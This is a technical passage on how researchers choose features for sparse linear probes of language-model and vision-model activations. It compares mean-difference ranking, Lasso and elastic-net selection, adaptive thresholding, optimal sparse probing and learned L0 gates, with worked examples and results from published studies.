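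A probe with only one feature doesn't need to combine features, so *Beyond SAEs* uses the absolute activation of the best dictionary entry directly as the score. It fits a logistic regression only for its five-entry probes.

### An example with three features

Suppose the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Let $c$ be some unrelated property of the text, with a Gaussian distribution, a mean of zero and a variance of 4. A layer has three features:

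- $A = y + c$
- $B = c$
- $C = A + e$, where $e$ is independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1

The label moves $A$ by 2, from an average of $-1$ on negatives to $+1$ on positives, while $c$ gives it a standard deviation of 2 within each class. With plenty of data, the scores are:

| Feature | Mean difference | Standardised difference | Mutual information | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 2 | 1.00 | 0.16 bits | 0.76 |
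| $B$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| $C$ | 2 | 1.00 | 0.16 bits | 0.76 |

$A$ and $C$ rank highest on all four scores, and $B$ has the lowest possible value on each. A researcher who wants two features will therefore keep $A$ and $C$.

A probe on $A$ alone predicts a positive when $A > 0$. On a positive example, this is correct whenever $c > -1$. Since $-1$ is half a standard deviation below the mean of $c$, the probe is right on positives with probability $\Phi(0.5)$, or about 69%. Its accuracy on negatives is the same by symmetry.

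The probe on the two highest-ranked features, $A$ and $C$, is still 69% accurate. $C$ differs from $A$ only by $e$, which is unrelated to the label, so $C$ provides no information about the label beyond what $A$ provides.

Adding $B$ instead makes the probe perfect, because $A - B = y$. $B$ alone carries no information about the label, but it equals the unwanted part of $A$. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. If the ranking discards it, refitting the probe on the remaining features cannot recover it.

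Single-feature rankings therefore keep duplicates and discard features that help only in combination with others. More data would not help, since the scores in the table are already assumed to be exact. Selecting features jointly can avoid both problems. Ranking by dense-probe weights can also avoid them in this example, because a dense probe with a light L1 penalty gives $A$ and $B$ large weights of opposite sign and $C$ almost none. But this works only if $B$ is still among the candidates. If a researcher first cuts 16,384 neurons to 1,024 by mean difference, and $B$'s position in that ranking is random, $B$ has a 1 in 16 chance of being kept.

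Whether keeping duplicates is a fault depends on the purpose. In a detector, $C$ wastes one of the $k$ places. Someone who wants to remove the concept from the network needs to know about $C$, because disabling $A$ alone would leave a copy intact.

### Separating the ranking from the classifier

In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) compared the mean difference with two rankings that depend on a trained classifier. Their features, which they call neurons, were the 768 coordinates of a layer's output in multilingual BERT, an early transformer language model. The concepts were grammatical attributes such as tense, number and gender. With nine languages, 13 attributes and three layers, they had 156 usable combinations.

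One of the two remaining rankings used the weights of a linear probe, following Dalvi and colleagues. The other came from a classifier that treats each coordinate as Gaussian and repeatedly adds the coordinate that most improves its performance.

Earlier studies had usually judged a ranking by the accuracy of the same classifier that produced it, so a strong classifier could make a poor ranking look good. Antverg and Belinkov separated ranking quality from classifier quality by testing every ranking with both the linear and the Gaussian classifier. They also tested each ranking in reverse order and added a random one, for a total of seven rankings and 14 pairings of ranking and classifier.

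In almost half of the 156 combinations, every proper ranking gave higher accuracy than the random one, and the random one gave higher accuracy than every reversed one, whichever classifier was used. This is the pattern we would expect if accuracy depended only on the quality of the ranking. In the other combinations, one classifier, sometimes the Gaussian and sometimes the linear, did better with random or deliberately bad coordinates than the other did with its own best ones.

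Some of the Gaussian classifier's accuracy came from memorisation. To measure this, the researchers assigned random labels to words and checked how well each classifier could learn them. Beyond a certain number of coordinates, the gap between accuracy on real and random labels was always larger for the linear classifier. The Gaussian classifier also failed badly on some attributes, occasionally doing worse than always guessing the most common label, because few of the informative coordinates were Gaussian.

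A fair comparison of rankings uses the same classifier for each. The linear classifier did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own when it used few coordinates, but worse when it used many. Ranking by mean difference gave decent accuracy, though usually lower than the other two, and was the most consistent across languages. Its top 100 coordinates for grammatical number in Spanish and in French had 70 in common, compared with 13 expected by chance.

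### Information the model encodes and information it uses

Antverg and Belinkov then tested whether the model used the selected coordinates. They first set these coordinates to zero, which had surprisingly little effect. In most cases they could zero about 400 of the 768 coordinates in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without changing the model's error rate. There were no clear differences between the rankings.

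They next moved the selected coordinates towards the average for a different value of the attribute, for example from past tense towards present:

$$h_j \leftarrow h_j + \alpha_j\,(q_j' - q_j)$$

where $q_j$ and $q_j'$ are the coordinate's averages for the old and new values. The step size $\alpha_j$ went from 8 for the highest-ranked coordinate down to zero for the lowest. A successful change kept the word but altered the attribute, such as turning "makes" into "made".

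The table shows the percentage of predictions that changed in this way in layer 12, at the point where moving more coordinates stopped helping. The number of coordinates moved is in brackets.

| Attribute | Linear-probe weights | Gaussian ranking | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

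The mean-difference ranking usually produced more of the intended changes with fewer coordinates, even though it had been the weakest ranking for probing. It also caused more unintended errors. In XLM-R, another multilingual model, the mean-difference and linear-probe rankings performed about equally well, and the Gaussian ranking again did worse.

Antverg and Belinkov concluded that the information a representation encodes overlaps with the information the model uses, but is not the same. They also concluded that ranking by mean difference tends to select coordinates the model uses. The evidence for the second conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the intervention moves each coordinate in proportion to its mean difference, so this ranking picks the coordinates that will move furthest. Zeroing does not have this bias, and it did not favour any ranking.

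### Why the mean difference is still the usual filter

Most work from 2025 and 2026 still selects features by mean difference. Kantamneni and colleagues used it on dictionaries of about 16,000 to one million latents. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) uses it to pick one, two or five latents for each of 35 tasks, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also compares class means. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), one test in SAEBench, a standard set of SAE evaluations, also chooses which latents to ablate by mean difference.

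Speed is the main reason to rank latents by mean difference. Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on all the available SAEs for one layer, across 113 datasets and many values of $k$, so a slow score would have made every run take much longer. Dense-probe weights are also hard to estimate in very wide dictionaries. With one million latents and 1,024 training examples, a dense probe has nearly a thousand weights per example, and many different sets of weights will fit the data equally well. Each mean difference involves only one latent, so its precision does not depend on the size of the dictionary, although some useless latent is more likely to score well by luck in a larger dictionary.

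Gurnee and colleagues recommend the mean difference when experiments must be extremely fast or very broad. Their results support this for detection. At $k=1$ no other score did better, and at $k=8$ its F1 was 0.016 lower than that of dense-probe weights. The mean difference is also a reasonable first filter if it keeps many more candidates than the final probe needs and a joint method then chooses among them.

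The ranking is much less reliable as a list of the features that represent a concept. To detect the phrase "living room", Kantamneni and colleagues took the eight latents with the largest mean difference. One responded to mentions of living rooms, but another's automatically generated description was "objects and materials related to scientific experiments". A language model asked to order the eight by relevance put the living-room latent first and the scientific one last. On prompts translated into French, a probe on the living-room latent alone had an AUC 0.024 higher than a probe on all eight.

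A low mean difference is even weaker evidence that a feature is irrelevant. The feature may cancel noise in another feature, as $B$ does, or the concept may be detectable only from the product of two features, each of which has the same average whether or not the concept is present.

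## Selecting a set of features together

A joint method fits several features at once, so the weight of each depends on what the others explain. This lets it drop a duplicate feature, or keep a neuron that is useful only for cancelling noise in another. The most common joint method is an L1 penalty, which controls the number of features indirectly, while other methods set an explicit limit.

### How an L1 penalty produces zeros

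An L1 penalty adds $\lambda \sum_j |w_j|$ to the training loss. Statisticians call a regression with this penalty the Lasso. It is easiest to see why some weights become exactly zero with squared error and orthonormal features, whose columns of values are perpendicular and have length one. Apart from a constant, the cost then splits into a separate term for each feature:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(w_j - c_j)^2 + \lambda |w_j|$$

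where $c_j$ is the weight that feature $j$ would have without the penalty.

Suppose $c_j$ is positive. For positive $w_j$, the slope of this cost is $w_j - c_j + \lambda$, which is zero at $w_j = c_j - \lambda$. But if $c_j$ is smaller than $\lambda$, the slope is positive for every positive $w_j$, and moving below zero also raises the cost, so the best weight is exactly zero. The same argument with the signs reversed covers negative $c_j$. The solution is

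$$w_j = \text{sign}(c_j)\,\max(|c_j| - \lambda,\ 0),$$

an operation called soft thresholding. With $\lambda = 1$, it turns the coefficients $(3,\ 1.5,\ 0.4)$ into $(2,\ 0.5,\ 0)$.

A ridge penalty, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_j w_j^2$, would instead divide each coefficient by $1+\lambda$ and give $(1.5,\ 0.75,\ 0.2)$. It produces no zeros because its slope shrinks to zero with the weight, while the slope of the L1 penalty stays at $\lambda$.

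Logistic regression has no such formula, but a similar rule applies. A weight stays at zero as long as moving it away from zero would reduce the loss by less than $\lambda$ per unit of weight. Researchers can't specify $k$ directly, so they usually solve the problem for a decreasing series of penalties. The solutions form the regularisation path, which runs from a probe with no features to one with nearly all of them.

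### Shrinkage and refitting

The penalty also shrinks the coefficients of the features it keeps. In the example, it reduces the coefficient of 3 by a third and the coefficient of 1.5 by two thirds. A researcher who chooses $\lambda$ for the best predictions will therefore tend to choose a small value, which weakens the useful features less but also lets in useless ones. Refitting the selected features without the penalty restores the coefficients to 3 and 1.5, so $\lambda$ only determines which features are kept.

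Bertsimas, Pauphilet and Van Parys (2017), in *Sparse Classification*, compared the Lasso with an exact method on synthetic data with 1,000 features, 30 of which determined the label. When they gave both methods the correct number of features, both found the right ones as the number of examples grew, though the exact method needed somewhat fewer. When they chose the number of features by validation score instead, the exact method soon settled near 30, while the Lasso kept far more, even with 1,900 examples.

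They also tried to distinguish two types of lung cancer from the activity of 14,858 genes in 1,145 patients, a problem about the size of a probe on one MLP layer. The Lasso reached an AUC of 0.987 with 171 genes, and exact sparse logistic regression reached 0.982 with 50. Nobody knows which genes are the right ones, so this result shows only that a much shorter list predicts almost as well.

### The elastic net and its early use on neurons

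An L1 penalty leaves it arbitrary how two identical features share a weight. The elastic net settles this by adding a ridge term:

$$\lambda_1 \sum_j |w_j| + \lambda_2 \sum_j w_j^2$$

If two identical features need a total weight of 2, giving all of it to one makes the sum of squares 4, while dividing it equally makes the sum 2, so the ridge term favours the equal split. Strongly correlated features therefore tend to enter or leave the model together, which Zou and Hastie (2005) called the grouping effect in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*. They also bounded the difference between two correlated features' weights when those weights have the same sign, and Zhou (2013), in *On grouping effect of elastic net*, extended the bound to weights of different signs. The extension matters for neurons because one neuron's activation may increase when a concept is present while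 another's decreases.

Dalvi and colleagues used the elastic net on neurons because they expected some properties to depend on individual neurons and others on groups. To choose the strengths of its two penalties, they trained probes for English parts of speech at many settings. Accuracy was 94.0% without any penalty and 93.4% with the strength they chose, $10^{-5}$ for both. An L1 penalty 100 times as strong reduced accuracy to about 83%, while a ridge penalty of that strength, used alone, left it at 93.7%.

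They then kept only the 10% of neurons with the highest or lowest ranks in a translation model and scored the probe with and without retraining it. The results for English parts of speech were:

| Neurons kept | Original weights | Retrained weights |
|---|---|---|
| All | 93.5% | – |
| Top 10% | 69.8% | 89.1% |
| Bottom 10% | 15.8% | 80.6% |

Retraining recovered most of the accuracy that the top neurons seemed to lack. It also raised the *bottom* neurons to 80.6%, so a good score after retraining does not mean that the other neurons lack the information. An accuracy of 89.1% is also not especially high for this task, since giving each word its most common part of speech, without looking at any neurons, was 91.6% accurate.

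### Sparse final layers in vision and language models

A classifier's final layer takes weighted sums of the features that the rest of the network computes. It has the same form as a linear probe, but its output is the model's own prediction. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, used the elastic net to replace the final layers of trained image and text classifiers with sparse ones. Existing software couldn't handle problems of this size, so they wrote a solver that computes a regularisation path for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in hours on one graphics processor.

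An ImageNet classifier needed only about 20 of its 2,048 features per class to stay close to its original accuracy. To test whether a layer's largest weights account for its predictions, the researchers used only the features with the $k$ largest weights, then only the remaining features, without retraining the weights in between.

| Task | Final layer | All features | Top $k$ only | All except top $k$ |
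|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, $k=10$ | Dense | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| ImageNet, $k=10$ | Sparse | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |
| Ten types of scene, $k=10$ | Dense | 83.3% | 83.6% | 81.2% |
| Ten types of scene, $k=10$ | Sparse | 77.4% | 77.4% | 10.0% |
| Text sentiment, $k=5$ | Dense | 91.5% | 53.1% | 91.3% |
| Text sentiment, $k=5$ | Sparse | 90.4% | 90.4% | 50.9% |

On sentiment, the five features with the largest weights in the dense layer did little better than guessing, and removing them made almost no difference. Inspecting only those five would reveal almost nothing about how the layer works. Dalvi and colleagues' results suggest that the same features might have scored better with retrained weights, but they would still not explain the dense layer's own predictions.

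Wong and colleagues also tested whether people could use the selected features. They showed each participant pictures of five features that a layer used for a class, without naming the class, and asked which of three photographs the model would match most strongly to that class. Participants were right 63% of the time with sparse layers and 36% with dense ones; random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

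The sparse layers also exposed a fault in a model that detects toxic comments. Its developers had trained it not to treat words about religion, nationality or sexuality as signs of toxicity. In the sparse version, such words made up 43% of the words associated with features for *non-toxic* text. In one example, adding "christianity" to a toxic comment lowered its toxicity score from 0.51 to 0.45. The comments in the published examples had scored only just above the threshold of 0.5, so a small drop was enough to change their classification.

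### When L1 selects the wrong feature

An L1 penalty can select an irrelevant feature even with unlimited data. For example, suppose a concept's strength is $y = U + V$, where $U$ and $V$ are uncorrelated features, each with mean zero and variance one. A third feature, $M$, also has variance one and has a correlation of 0.6 with both $U$ and $V$, but it doesn't help predict $y$ once $U$ and $V$ are known.

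When the penalty $\lambda$ is large enough, every weight is zero. As $\lambda$ decreases, a feature enters when its covariance with the still unexplained part of $y$ reaches $\lambda$. At the start, this covariance is 1 for $U$ and $V$ and $0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2$ for $M$, so the irrelevant feature $M$ enters first.

$M$ also stays in. Until $\lambda$ falls to 0.7, it is the only feature with a non-zero weight. Below 0.7, the solution is

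$$w_U = w_V = 1 - \tfrac{10}{7}\lambda, \qquad w_M = \tfrac{5}{7}\lambda,$$

so $M$ keeps a positive weight until the penalty disappears. No value of $\lambda$ selects just $U$ and $V$. A search over all pairs would have found them at once, because together they explain $y$ perfectly, while $M$ with either of them explains only 78% of its variance.

The general requirement for the Lasso to select the right features is the irrepresentable condition. Let $S$ be the set of truly relevant features, $\Sigma_{SS}$ their covariance matrix, and $\Sigma_{jS}$ the covariances of an irrelevant feature $j$ with them. The condition is

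$$\left|\,\Sigma_{jS}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,\text{sign}(w_S)\right| < 1 \quad \text{for every } j \notin S.$$

The product $\Sigma_{jS}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}$ contains the weights that best predict feature $j$ from the relevant features. The condition requires the sum of these weights to have an absolute value below one, after reversing the sign of each weight whose feature counts against the concept. In the example, the weights add up to 1.2, so the condition fails. If $y$ were $U - V$, the weights would cancel and the condition would hold. *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso* proves that the condition is almost necessary and sufficient for the Lasso to find the right features as the amount of data grows.

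Polysemantic neurons make the condition hard to satisfy. A neuron that responds to many things is likely to share some triggers with several of the neurons that matter, and the more of those there are, the weaker each overlap needs to be to violate the condition. If 16 uncorrelated neurons with positive weights determine the concept, an irrelevant neuron violates the condition once its average correlation with them exceeds 1/16, or about 0.06, in absolute value. This could happen by chance. If each irrelevant neuron's correlations with the 16 were random, with a standard deviation of 0.1, their sum would have a standard deviation of 0.4. In a layer of 16,384 neurons, about 1.2% of the irrelevant ones, or roughly 200, would then violate the condition.

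A researcher cannot check the condition directly without already knowing which features are relevant, so it makes sense to treat the features chosen by L1 as candidates and use another method to select among them. Bertsimas and colleagues likewise cite researchers who consider the Lasso good at screening features but poor at selecting them.

### Adaptive thresholding

Adaptive thresholding starts with many features and repeatedly discards the weakest. Gurnee and colleagues describe the procedure as follows:

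1. Train a logistic regression with an elastic-net penalty on all the neurons, or on a large set that survives a quick filter.
2. Keep the neurons with the largest absolute weights, up to a limit set in advance.
3. Retrain the probe on those neurons alone.
4. Lower the limit and repeat until the smallest $k$ of interest.

Retraining after each cut makes this method better than taking the top $k$ weights of one dense probe, because the remaining weights can adjust to the loss of the removed neurons. In the example above, a light penalty gives $U$ and $V$ weights near 1 and $M$ a weight near zero, so the first cut removes $M$ and leaves the right pair.

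One run produces a probe for every $k$ in the schedule. Repeatedly halving the number of neurons from 1,024 to one takes 11 fits, and the later fits take very little compute. Gurnee and colleagues used this method to measure how performance changes between $k = 256$ and $k = 1$ across their seven Pythia models.

Adaptive thresholding doesn't guarantee the best set, because it can't bring back a neuron it has discarded. In the example, the run has already discarded $M$ when it reaches $k=1$, so it must keep $U$ or $V$. Each of these explains 50% of the variance of $y$ on its own, while $M$ explains 72%. Because the best single feature isn't part of the best pair, no method that only shrinks or grows one list can find the best set at both sizes. Duplicate neurons can also cause errors. If two identical neurons split a weight of 2 equally, each has a weight of 1, so cutting to one neuron keeps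 a third neuron with a weight of 1.2.

### Optimal sparse probing

Optimal sparse probing searches for the best set of $k$ features and can prove that the set it finds is the best. Its score is linear, like those of the probes above, but Gurnee and colleagues trained it with the hinge loss, $\max(0,\ 1 - y_i(w^\top x_i + b))$, which is zero for examples that the probe classifies correctly by a sufficient margin. Bertsimas and colleagues developed the solver by extending a linear regression method, introduced in *Sparse High-Dimensional Regression* (2017), to classification.

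The method solves

$$\min_{w,\,b}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(y_i,\ w^\top x_i + b) + \frac{1}{2\gamma}\|w\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|w\|_0 \le k$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and a smaller $\gamma$ means a stronger ridge penalty. Let $s_j$ be 1 if the probe may use feature $j$ and 0 if not, and let $c(s)$ be the lowest cost achievable with the features that $s$ selects. Optimisation theory provides a second, equivalent formula for this cost, the dual:

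$$c(s) = \max_{\alpha}\ \Big[-D(\alpha) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_{j} s_j\, g_j^2\Big], \qquad g_j = \sum_{i} \alpha_i x_{ij}$$

Here $\alpha$ has one number per training example, and these numbers must add up to zero. The term $D(\alpha)$ comes from the loss and does not depend on $s$.

In the dual, $s_j$ appears only as a multiplier of $g_j^2$. Because $c(s)$ is a maximum over all permitted values of $\alpha$, any one value gives a lower bound on the cost. After training a probe on one set $s'$, the researcher can therefore reuse its $\alpha$ to bound the cost of every other set:

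$$c(s) \ \ge\ c(s') - \frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{d} (s_j - s'_j)\, g_j^2$$

This bound is a cutting plane, or cut. It lets the search reject sets without training a probe on them:

1. Train a probe on an initial set, such as one from the Lasso, and compute its cut.
2. Use an integer-programming solver to find the set with the lowest possible cost under all the cuts so far.
3. Train a probe on that set and add its cut.
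4. Repeat until the lowest possible cost equals the cost of the best probe found.

The earlier example shows the saving. Suppose $k=2$, the loss is half the mean squared error plus half the sum of squared weights ($\gamma=1$), and we add any number of features that, like $N$, are uncorrelated with everything else. The search starts with $U$ and $M$, which give a loss of 0.527.

| Pair | Lower bound after fitting $U, M$ | Lower bound after also fitting $V, M$ |
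|---|---|---|
| $U, M$ | 0.527 (exact) | 0.527 (exact) |
| $V, M$ | 0.342 | 0.527 (exact) |
| $U, V$ | 0.402 | 0.402 |
| $U, N$ | 0.650 | 0.650 |
| $V, N$ | 0.464 | 0.650 |
| $M, N$ | 0.589 | 0.589 |

After the first fit, $V$ and $M$ have the lowest bound, so the search tries them next. After the second, $U$ and $V$ have the lowest bound, and fitting them gives an objective value of 0.500. Every other pair's bound is higher than that, so $U$ and $V$ are the best pair. If the other 16,381 neurons in a layer were all like $N$, three fits would be enough to find the best of 134 million pairs.

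The ridge penalty makes these bounds useful. With a weaker penalty ($\gamma = 10$), fitting $U$ and $M$ would give a lower bound of $-0.9$ for $U$ and $V$, which rules out nothing because the value being bounded cannot be negative. *A unified approach to mixed-integer optimization problems with logical constraints* (2019) reports that even an artificially added ridge penalty makes this kind of search more tractable. But a strong penalty also shrinks the weights and can change which set is best. Gurnee and colleagues often had to use a fairly strong penalty to get an answer in reasonable time.

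The search always finds an optimal set in a finite number of steps, but it may take a very long time. In one of the synthetic experiments by Bertsimas and colleagues, it took fewer than 20 cuts and a few seconds with many examples, but when examples were scarce it took thousands of cuts and reached a three-minute limit. The search often found the best set early and spent most of its time proving that nothing was better, so stopping it early may still give the best set, but without the proof.

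"Optimal" refers to the training cost for the chosen loss, ridge penalty and candidates. It doesn't ensure the best score on new data, or that the selected features are the ones that generated the labels. Bertsimas and colleagues do prove that the true features have the lowest classification error, with high probability, once the number of examples exceeds a threshold no larger than

$$C(2 + \sigma^2)\,k \log(p - k)$$

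where $p$ is the number of features, $\sigma^2$ the noise variance and $C$ a constant. Doubling $k$ roughly doubles this bound, while doubling the number of candidates from 16,384 adds only about 7%. The proof assumes independent Gaussian examples and equal weights on the true features, and neural activations are often far from Gaussian.

### Learned on/off gates

A third approach gives each feature a gate, $z_j$, and uses gradient descent to learn which gates to open. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017) developed this method in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L_0 Regularization* to remove weights from neural networks during training. The probe's weights become $w_j = \tilde{w}_j z_j$, and the penalty grows with the number of open gates. Unlike an L1 penalty, it doesn't depend on the size of the weights, so it doesn't shrink them.

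A gate that can only be 0 or 1 has no useful gradient. Louizos and colleagues therefore made each gate random during training, with a distribution called the hard concrete. To sample a gate, the program draws $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes

$$r = \text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{\log u - \log(1-u) + \theta_j}{\beta}\right), \qquad z_j = \min\big(1,\ \max(0,\ 1.2r - 0.1)\big)$$

where sigmoid is the function $1/(1+e^{-x})$, $\theta_j$ is learned, and $\beta$ controls how often the gate takes intermediate values. The second step stretches $r$ from the interval $(0, 1)$ to $(-0.1, 1.1)$ and cuts off the ends, which makes the gate exactly 0 or exactly 1 a good part of the time. With $\theta_j = 0$ and $\beta = 0.5$, each happens about 23% of the time.

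The probability that a gate is open, even partly, has a simple formula:

$$P(z_j \neq 0) = \text{sigmoid}(\theta_j + \beta \log 11)$$

Training minimises the average loss over random gates plus $\lambda$ times the sum of these probabilities. The sum is the expected number of features in use. Both terms have gradients with respect to $\theta_j$. After training, the gate is fixed at $\min(1, \max(0,\ 1.2\,\text{sigmoid}(\theta_j) - 0.1))$. When $\theta_j$ is below about $-2.4$, the gate is zero and the feature drops out.

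The method takes about as much computation as ordinary gradient training and can handle very many features. However, the result may depend on the starting values and the random noise, and the selected set is not guaranteed to be the best one. As with L1, the researcher sets a penalty instead of $k$ and may have to try several values to get the desired number of features.

Researchers have also used these gates to choose neurons for interventions, which change a model's activations to change its output. *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking* (2021) describes a search for the fewest neurons that would make a language model favour, for example, the incorrect form of a verb over the correct one. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) starts from a ranking based on activation differences and gradients, then refines the set of neurons and the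 size of each change together, because the effect of changing one neuron can depend on which others change.

### How the selection methods compare

Gurnee and colleagues also included optimal sparse probing in their Pythia comparison. The table shows how much average F1 on held-out data differs from the average F1 achieved by ranking neurons by mean difference.

| $k$ | Optimal sparse probing | Top weights of a dense L1 probe |
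|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.001 | −0.014 |
| 2 | +0.004 | −0.004 |
| 3 | +0.009 | +0.004 |
| 4 | +0.010 | +0.008 |
| 5 | +0.011 | +0.010 |
| 6 | +0.012 | +0.013 |
| 7 | +0.012 | +0.015 |
| 8 | +0.012 | +0.016 |

Optimal sparse probing was the best method for selecting two to five neurons, and selecting by the dense probe's weights was best for six or more. Neither was much better than selecting by the mean difference, although optimal sparse probing took 53 seconds, about 180 times as long as the mean difference.

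Three factors help explain why a method with an optimality guarantee lost to a heuristic. The team gave it only the 50 neurons with the largest mean difference in each layer, while the dense probe had 1,024 candidates. They also stopped it after 60 seconds, a limit it often reached at larger $k$, so many of its results were not proven optimal. Finally, the guarantee applies to the penalised training loss, while the table reports F1 on new data.

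With only 50 candidates, searching for the best pair or triple needs no special algorithm. There are 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples, and a computer that fits a thousand probes a second could try them all in about 20 seconds. But there are about 537 million sets of eight, and trying them all would take six days.

Joint selection could also matter a great deal for some concepts without changing the averages much. If it raised F1 by 0.10 on one concept in ten and left the others unchanged, the average gain would be only 0.01.

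Gurnee and colleagues suggest adaptive thresholding for studies that cover a wide range of $k$, and optimal sparse probing when the researcher needs a formal guarantee and has enough compute. They did not include adaptive thresholding in the comparison, so they recommend it more for its convenience than for measured accuracy. In general, they propose finding promising layers and neurons with a fast ranking, then using an exact method to improve and verify the selection.

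Such a search leaves out redundant neurons. Gurnee and colleagues suggest finding them by iterative pruning, in which the researcher removes the selected neurons from the candidates and runs the search again.

### Choosing the number of features

To choose $k$, a researcher trains probes of several sizes, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8 features, and plots the validation score against $k$. Bertsimas and colleagues expect the curve to rise while the probe lacks useful features and to fall once it starts fitting noise, so they choose the peak. On their synthetic data, this worked well for the exact method.

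A probe's curve may instead flatten out, and its peak may then be at a much larger $k$ than the last important gain. Wong and colleagues chose the sparsest model whose accuracy was within 5% of the best. The chosen $k$ depends strongly on this tolerance. In the Pythia comparison, optimal sparse probing had an average F1 of 0.902 at $k=8$. A 5% tolerance would give $k=2$, with an F1 of 0.861, while a 1% tolerance would give $k=6$, with 0.896. Choosing $k$ therefore partly means deciding how much accuracy to give up for a shorter list, so a report should include the whole curve.

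The choice of performance measure also matters. Once a probe separates the classes almost perfectly, F1 and AUC can hardly rise further, but the logistic loss can still fall as the gap between the classes widens. Gurnee and colleagues plotted this loss against $k$ for two-word compounds in early layers of Pythia 1B. As $k$ grew, the loss fell roughly as a power law and then abruptly stopped falling. They suggest that the value of $k$ where this happens may indicate how many neurons the model uses to represent a compound.

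A second curve for randomly chosen features shows how much the selection contributes at each number of features. *NeuroActiSep* (2026) makes this comparison for a probe that detects language models' factual errors, drawing the random neurons from the same layers as the selected ones. On the question-answering dataset TriviaQA, the selected neurons beat the random average in every model and at every size. On other data, their advantage lasted only up to 64 neurons in a Mistral model and, by a slight margin, up to 128 in a Llama model. A few hundred random neurons recovered much of the signal. Beyond the point where the two curves meet, which neurons were selected means little, even if the probe performs well.

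### A concept with no small set of neurons

Accuracy does not always level off at a small $k$. When Gurnee and colleagues searched for neurons that indicate false statements, using a dataset of true and false completions of factual sentences, accuracy kept rising until it reached 90% at a $k$ of about 1,024. They had expected to find a dedicated "falsehood" neuron. They had filtered each layer to 1,024 neurons before training the probes, so the curve may have ended there because no candidates were left.

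Many weak features can produce a curve like this. Suppose 1,024 independent Gaussian neurons each differ between true and false statements by just 0.08 standard deviations. A probe on $k$ of them separates the classes by $0.08\sqrt{k}$ standard deviations, which gives the following accuracies when the classes are equally common:

| $k$ | 1 | 8 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 51.6% | 54.5% | 62.6% | 73.9% | 90.0% |

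In this calculation, the full probe works well, but every neuron is equally informative, so better selection would make no difference. Real neurons are neither independent nor equally informative, so the calculation shows only that a probe can reach 90% accuracy even when no neuron is worth inspecting.

Gurnee and colleagues found a similar result for particular prefixes and suffixes. A dense probe detected them fairly accurately, but sparse probes did not. They explain this result differently. A prefix or suffix is a property of a single token, so the information is already in the token's embedding (the vector that represents it at the model's input), and devoting neurons in the MLP layers to it would add little.

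## Choosing what to probe: neurons, autoencoder latents or the whole activation

If no small set of neurons detects a concept, a better selection method may not help, because the concept may not align with individual neurons. A researcher can instead probe the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), where a single latent might represent the concept, or train a dense probe on the whole activation, which requires no feature selection.

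The best input for a probe depends on its purpose. Detection requires the input that gives the highest score on new data, while studying the network requires one that gives a short list of features a person can understand. Most published comparisons measure detection, although researchers developed sparse autoencoders (SAEs) mainly to make networks easier to interpret.

### Neurons compared with random directions

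In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues used their 21 two-word compounds to test whether neurons are better features than arbitrary directions. They multiplied the activations by a random Gaussian matrix, making each new coordinate a random mixture of all the neurons. From each set of coordinates, original and mixed, they took the 100 with the largest mean difference, trained a one-feature probe on each, and compared the 50 best F1 scores on held-out data. They averaged the results for the mixed coordinates over five random matrices.

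Individual neurons detected the compounds better than the mixtures did. Usually one to five neurons scored well above the rest, though all of the top 50 had high scores. The negative examples were fairly easy, since each contained one word of the compound paired with a different word. The team thinks a harder test would have shown a larger advantage for neurons.

The advantage exists only for small probes. A random Gaussian matrix is almost certainly invertible, so multiplying by it loses no information, and a dense probe without a penalty would do equally well in either set of coordinates.

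### Neurons in larger models

The same 2023 study tested whether larger models represent concepts with fewer neurons, using seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. On average, probes of larger models needed fewer neurons to reach the same performance.

In larger models, probes could detect programming languages and facts about people from fewer neurons, but the number needed for parts of speech and compounds changed little. The smallest models seemed to use the fewest neurons for some of the simplest properties of the text.

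The team suggests two opposing causes. Larger models learn rarer concepts that smaller ones lack, and some of these concepts may get their own neuron. Larger models may also split a broad concept among several neurons. For example, a small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, Python constants and words capitalized for emphasis online. A probe for "all capitals" would then need more neurons in the larger model.

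The larger models also have more neurons to choose from. Pythia 70M has six layers of 2,048 neurons and Pythia 6.9B has 32 layers of 16,384, so the larger model's best neuron is more likely to fit a concept by chance. But chance should improve the fit for every concept, so it doesn't explain why only some improved. The results cover a single family of models, the largest of which was less than a tenth the size of the leading models of 2023.

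Even a neuron that detects a concept well can be hard to describe. When Gurnee and colleagues probed for types of athlete, they found neurons that respond to almost anything connected with a sport, including its players' names. The neuron for ice-hockey players was an exception and seems to respond to Canada instead.

### How an autoencoder turns an activation into latents

An SAE has an encoder, which computes a value for each latent from the activation $x$, and a decoder, which uses those values to rebuild the activation:

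$$f = \phi(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column $d_j$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one direction in the dictionary, and the reconstruction is $\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j f_j d_j$. Training adjusts the weights and biases to bring $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ while keeping most of the values in $f$ at zero.

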